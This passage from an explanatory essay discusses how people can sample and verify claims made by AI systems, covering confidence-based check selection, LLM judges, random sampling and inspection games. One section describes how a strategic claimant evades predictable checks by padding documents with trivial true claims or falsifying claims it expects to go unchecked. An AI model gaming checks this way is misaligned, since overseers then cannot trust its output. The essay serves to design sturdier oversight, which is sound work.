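Asking a model which of its claims people should check can also work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) had language models choose which of their classifications of disaster-related tweets a person should check. Checking these gave better results overall than checking a random set. They note that language models tend to answer even when they are uncertain, so the chosen set can miss confident mistakes. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a more careful design, which trains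 a second model on checked examples to predict errors from the first model's stated confidence.

Uncertainty is less reliable for choosing what people should label to train a model. In *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (2026), a program learns to read sheet music from examples that people have transcribed. Choosing the examples it was most or least uncertain about worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. People may also make more mistakes on hard examples. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) simulates this on small tables of data. It recommends comparing every selection rule with random choice at each labeling budget, and asking several people or an expert to label the hardest cases.

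Using an automatic judge to find errors may not reduce human labelling, because people must first measure how often the judge is wrong. Choi and colleagues tested eight models in pairs, with one model answering questions and the other judging the answers. Only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels on text questions than having people check a random sample of answers directly, and none did on questions with images.

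A judge can have this problem even when its accuracy is high. Suppose 80% of answers are right, and a judge accepts 95% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. The judge is correct 86% of the time, mainly because it accepts most answers and most answers are right. By Choi and colleagues' formula, correcting for its mistakes would take more than twice as many human labels as checking answers directly.

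### Keeping a random share

The fourth habit, checking a random sample, requires the fewest assumptions about AI output. It gives a valid estimate of the error rate even if errors cluster, contradict no other claims or come with high confidence. It does assume that the checker's verdicts are right and that the sample is really drawn at random.

Choi and colleagues show why it matters how the checked answers are chosen. Suppose someone has checked 200 of 8,000 answers and found 160 right. Without knowing how that person chose the 200, we can say only that the share of all answers that are right is between 2%, if every unchecked answer is wrong, and 99.5%, if every unchecked answer is right.

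It is already common to check both doubtful and random items. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a language model helped decide the correct values for data taken from clinical trial plans. Experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and 24 others drawn at random. They agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 low-confidence items and all 24 random ones.

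The researchers conclude that the result is about as accurate as having two people do the whole job independently, but the counts are too small to show this. With no errors in 24 random checks, up to 12% of the remaining items could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. The results are also weak evidence that low confidence marked the worse items. If the five disagreements had been spread at random over the 64 items, all five would have fallen among the 40 low-confidence items about 9% of the time.

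### A claimant who can predict the checks

Ordinary mistakes stay where they are, whatever the checker does. A claimant who gains from false claims can arrange the document around the checks.

The simplest way to get false claims past random checks is to add true ones. A document with two false claims among 20 passes five random checks 55% of the time. Adding 60 true but trivial claims raises this to 88%. Bańka and Chudziak recommend increasing the number of checks with the number of claims, or limiting the document's length.

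The claimant can also predict which claims the checker will choose. If the checker always verifies central claims, or always those with low confidence, the claimant can safely falsify the rest. A claimant who knew about Park and colleagues' review-value queue could overstate the scope of a finding and expect nobody to check it.

*Inspection Games* (2002), a handbook chapter by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, covers contests between an inspector with limited resources and someone who may break the rules. In the simplest version, a claimant hides one false claim among n, and a checker can verify b of them. If the claimant can predict which b will be checked, they can hide the false claim among the rest, and it won't be caught. If the checker picks the b claims at random, the chance of catching the false one is b/n wherever it is hidden. No plan can guarantee more, because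 if the claimant also hides the false claim at random, any b checks find it with probability b/n.

The checker should still favour claims that would do more harm if false. Suppose a document has 80 claims and the checker can verify 20. Ten of the claims are central and would each do 5 units of harm if false and not caught, while the other 70 would each do 1 unit.

| Plan | Expected harm from the claimant's best false claim |
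|---|---|
| 20 claims drawn at random from all 80 | 3.75 |
| All 10 central claims and the same 10 others every time | 1.00 |
| All 10 central claims and 10 others drawn at random | 0.86 |
| Each central claim with probability 5/6, each other claim with probability 1/6 | 0.83 |

The last plan is the best possible. It makes the expected harm the same for every claim, since 5 × 1/6 = 1 × 5/6, so the claimant gains nothing by choosing one claim over another. Always checking the central claims and a random sample of the rest is almost as good and much simpler.

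Drawing the minor claims at random helps more when several are false. If ten of the 70 are false, ten random checks find at least one 81% of the time, while checking a fixed list that the claimant has seen finds none.

Penalties can make even a small chance of detection enough to deter false claims. Suppose a claimant gains 1 unit from a false claim if nobody catches it and loses 4 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is π, the expected gain is (1 − π) − 4π, which is negative once π exceeds 20%. In the 80-claim document, checking 17 claims at random passes this threshold, while checking a fixed list of 17 deters false claims only on that list.

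When the checker and the claimant each choose without knowing the other's choice, neither can settle on a predictable one. If the checker always checks, the claimant stays honest and the checks find nothing, so the checker has reason to stop. Once the checker stops, the claimant has reason to make false claims again. A checker can avoid this cycle by publicly committing to check 17 random claims in every document. The checker can safely publish the number, but must pick the claims after the claimant has finished the document.

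The argument about penalties applies to AI systems only if catching their errors changes their output. Training could cause that change without any planning by the system. If training penalises only the errors that checkers find, and the checkers always look at the same kinds of claim, nothing in training discourages errors elsewhere. The b/n result holds even if catching errors doesn't change the output, because it covers the worst place for an error, whatever caused it.

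### How far the matrix and anchor results carry over

These results may be useful guidance for checking AI claims because much of their logic doesn't depend on tables of numbers. Checking one claim helps us judge others only if a known relationship connects them. Two unconnected groups of claims need separate checks, just as two unconnected groups of posts need separate anchors. A document can also agree with every check and still be wrong, like the 4 × 6 table whose top-left entry the span test missed.

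Some AI output has a structure that lets people infer entries they haven't checked. If a language model copies figures from a set of accounts, the rows and columns have to add up to their totals, so a checker can work out some figures from others. If it compiles measured differences between points on a map, the checker can use the resistance formula to choose which positions to verify.

The argument against applying these methods to AI claims is that most claims have no such structure. A body of claims has no rank, so there is no equivalent of r(m + n − r) for calculating how many checks would settle it. The formulas for anchors assume uncorrelated errors with known variances, but a model that misreads a source may repeat the mistake in every claim it draws from that source. It also isn't clear what coherence would mean for prose.

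| Result | What it needs from a body of AI claims | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-rate formula and random share | Checks drawn at random, with correct verdicts | Applies directly |
| Random checks against a claimant who predicts them | A draw that stays hidden until the document is final | Applies directly |
| Clue counting and inference by rules | Rules that hold without exceptions | Applies to some parts of documents |
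| Anchor placement | Numbers linked by measured differences, with uncorrelated errors | Applies to some figures, an analogy elsewhere |
| Two-phase sampling | Errors that cluster around visible features | An analogy, with mixed evidence from experiments |
| Span test and leverage scores | Claims that are weighted sums of a few others | An analogy |

The analogies can also conflict. A good single anchor is close to many other points, which suggests checking the claims that support the most others. Leverage scores can instead favour isolated entries, as they did for the small block in the two-block table. In Marta's profile, the isolated entries are the pair of claims about her brother. A checker who follows both analogies has to divide the checks between central and isolated claims, and neither theory gives the proportions.
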